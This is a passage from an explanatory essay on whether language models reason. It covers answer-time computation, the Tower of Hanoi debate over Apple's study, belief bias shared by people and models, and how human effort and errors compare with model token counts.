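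That may be true, but a defender could explain away any failure by naming something else that the task required. As with people, the excuse needs evidence that the system succeeds once the obstacle is removed. For the shuffled alphabet, that means letting the model use a program to count and checking whether it then finds the analogy.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner warns against the opposite mistake of comparing machines with an idealised person. He calls it "anthropofabulation", which combines human-centred definitions with an exaggerated view of human abilities. A critic makes this mistake by failing a model for choosing the wrong cards in Wason's task while forgetting that most students also choose wrongly. Millière and Rathkopf add that an unfamiliar method does not prove incompetence. A model that adds in a way no person would can still add if its method works for new numbers.

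### More computation at answer time

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and does a limited amount of computation for each one. If it has to answer at once, all its work must fit within that limit, and theorists have shown that many problems that need one step after another don't fit. Writing intermediate steps first gives the model more computation and lets it use what it has written in later steps, much as pencil and paper help a person.

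Developers now train some language models, called reasoning models, to write out intermediate steps, largely by rewarding correct answers. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that a model did better on difficult mathematics and science questions when it could produce more tokens before answering. A model's failure when it is limited to few tokens is therefore poor evidence that it lacks an ability.

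Jonas Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can do extra computation without writing anything. In one test problem, someone makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, but has to buy larger jars because something was too big. With only a few rounds of computation, the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, but with more rounds it switched to "glow sticks". Nobody had retrained it or changed the question, so the first answer reflected too little computation rather than a lack of ability.

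Machines, like people, use more resources when they reason more. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* reports that extra reasoning made the strongest models less easily swayed by how options were presented, such as which one was preselected. But in one of these settings, OpenAI's GPT-5 was nearly 30 times as expensive to run at a low level of reasoning as at the minimum, and more than 100 times as expensive at a medium level. For a minor choice, such as between two brands of printer paper, it may be better to accept a biased answer than to pay for the extra reasoning.

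Machines can now imitate more than the effortless part of human thought, which Constantin believed was their limit when she wrote her essay in 2019, before reasoning models existed. The Yale Review reports that AI systems have earned gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Contestants get nine hours to write full proofs for six new problems, so the first idea that comes to mind is rarely enough. Even if the systems don't deliberate as people do, the medals show that a machine can work through an unfamiliar problem over many steps, which is much of what deliberate thinking does for people.

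### The Tower of Hanoi

Some of the best-known evidence against machine reasoning comes from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold discs temporarily. The player may move only one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple asked reasoning models to write out every move needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The models solved small towers but failed completely once the towers were large enough. Giving them the method in the prompt made little difference. The researchers took this to suggest a fundamental limit on the models' reasoning.

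Alex Lawsen replied that the largest towers needed more text than the models could produce. When he asked several models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, they did well. The table shows how much the length of the answer could matter if each move takes ten tokens to write and a solver who knows the method gets each move right 99.9% of the time.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of no mistake |
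|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 70 | 99% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically none |

The Apple team allowed up to 64,000 tokens. On these assumptions, no model could have written out the solution for 15 discs, so that failure can't be used to judge a model's reasoning. But the solution for ten discs would fit easily, and the models failed there too. One of them typically made its first mistake at around the hundredth move, which output limits can't explain.

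Small slips could explain part of the collapse. In the last column, the solver's ability never changes, yet its success rate falls from 88% to 2% between 7 and 12 discs, because one mistake ruins the whole answer. A score can therefore collapse suddenly even when reasoning ability does not. Slips do not explain another of Apple's findings, that models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, although they had tokens left. The models may have been unable to use more steps, or training may have taught them to cut long answers short.

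Lawsen's test also has a weakness, because the program for this puzzle appears in many textbooks and a model could reproduce it without working anything out. Apple did not test people. At one move a second, a person would need just over nine hours to solve the puzzle with 15 discs, and few would finish without a mistake. If someone gave up and wrote down the general method, most teachers would say that they understood the puzzle. The failures show that these models could not reliably carry out a long procedure by writing down each move, which matters to anyone who needs that done, but they don't show that the models couldn't reason.

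### Which errors do people and models share?

Language models can show belief bias, accepting an argument because its conclusion is believable, as people do. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) tested people and five language models on newly written arguments, so that the models could not have memorised the answers. Like people, all the models reasoned better when belief and logic agreed. The models also tended to do better on Wason's card task when the rule was realistic. On both kinds of problem, the models' overall accuracy was similar to people's or higher.

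People and models made somewhat different mistakes on the card task, where both had to choose exactly two cards. People often chose the two that the rule mentioned, which in Wason's version would be the D and the 3. The models did this less often, but more often chose a card like the K, to which the rule doesn't apply. This difference is only suggestive, because the models' errors changed somewhat with the scoring method.

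Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the shared errors. The models may have copied bad reasoning from the human writing they learned from, in which case we can learn little from the similarity about how either kind of mind works. Or they may have learned, as people do, that believable conclusions are usually true. Belief bias would then be a side effect of learning from a world in which the bias usually helps, although it causes mistakes on a logic test.

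These were older models, such as GPT-3.5, and the errors they shared with people may not persist in later ones. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, a 2023 study of OpenAI's models, found that tempting wrong answers became common as the models grew and then largely disappeared in ChatGPT. People have not changed in the same way, so psychologists who use a language model in place of human subjects have to check which model it is.

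Researchers have also compared effort. Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues gave people and reasoning models seven types of problem, timed the people and counted the tokens that the models produced before answering. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. Arithmetic required the least effort from both groups, and puzzles with coloured grids required the most. For one model, DeepSeek-R1, Hu and Wang's *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that people's times and the model's token counts had an average correlation of 0.57 within a type of problem and a correlation of 0.97 across types. The 0.97 is based on only seven points, one for each type.

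If people and models both put more effort into harder problems, that doesn't prove they solve them in the same way. The psychologist Marin Dujmović compares them to a bird and a car, which both take longer over a longer journey, though the bird flaps its wings and the car burns petrol. Ivan Vankov and colleagues found that changing a model's reasoning-effort setting hardly affected its accuracy on five of six tasks, and that the model could write at length about 2 + 2. They suspect that the number of tokens partly reflects a learned tendency to be wordy.

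Hu and Wang tested this suspicion with two models at three effort settings, and the match with human times stayed almost the same. This is weak evidence because the settings barely changed how much the models wrote on some tasks. Their arithmetic results are more useful. The models used more tokens on harder sums, such as those with three numbers instead of two, in 47 of 48 comparisons. If the models were merely wordy, their token counts would not follow the difficulty of the sums so closely.

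People and models also tend to fail on the same problems. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, gave 120 people and eight models short stories with the middle missing and asked them to choose between two explanations of what happened. In one story, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and at the end the performers have to make something seem like part of the act. The correct explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance. People chose correctly 85% of the time on problems that at least three quarters of the models got right, but 49% on problems that at least three quarters of the models got wrong.

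Arthur takes the shared mistakes as a sign that the models were reasoning rather than remembering answers. But with two options, 49% is about what guessing would produce, and on some of these problems the official answer may be no better than the other. The answers came from the people who wrote the stories' missing middles, not from a rule of logic. When most models and half the people disagree with the answer key, the key is worth rechecking, as Wason's and Kahneman's standards were.

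Still, on these tasks, models are more likely to fail on problems that people also find hard, which suggests that their errors are not random. These 2026 studies tested models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may fail less often or on different problems.

People and models clearly differ when they get stuck. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared successful and failed attempts at the same coloured-grid puzzles. People's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas models wrote more when they failed. The models' failed attempts also contained more phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider", even compared with successful attempts of similar length. A set of intuitive problems gave similar results, though less clearly for people. On a third task, about relations between things, the pattern depended on the method of analysis,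 and each model made only five to eight errors.

Some people seem to abandon a puzzle early, while others work on it for a long time and still fail. Among failed attempts, the fastest quarter typically involved 16 changes to the grid and the slowest quarter 79. Giving up can be resource-rational for a person who has a better use for the time. A model has no competing use for the time, and if its training rewards right answers without penalizing length, that training gives it no incentive to stop, even though someone has to pay for the extra tokens.
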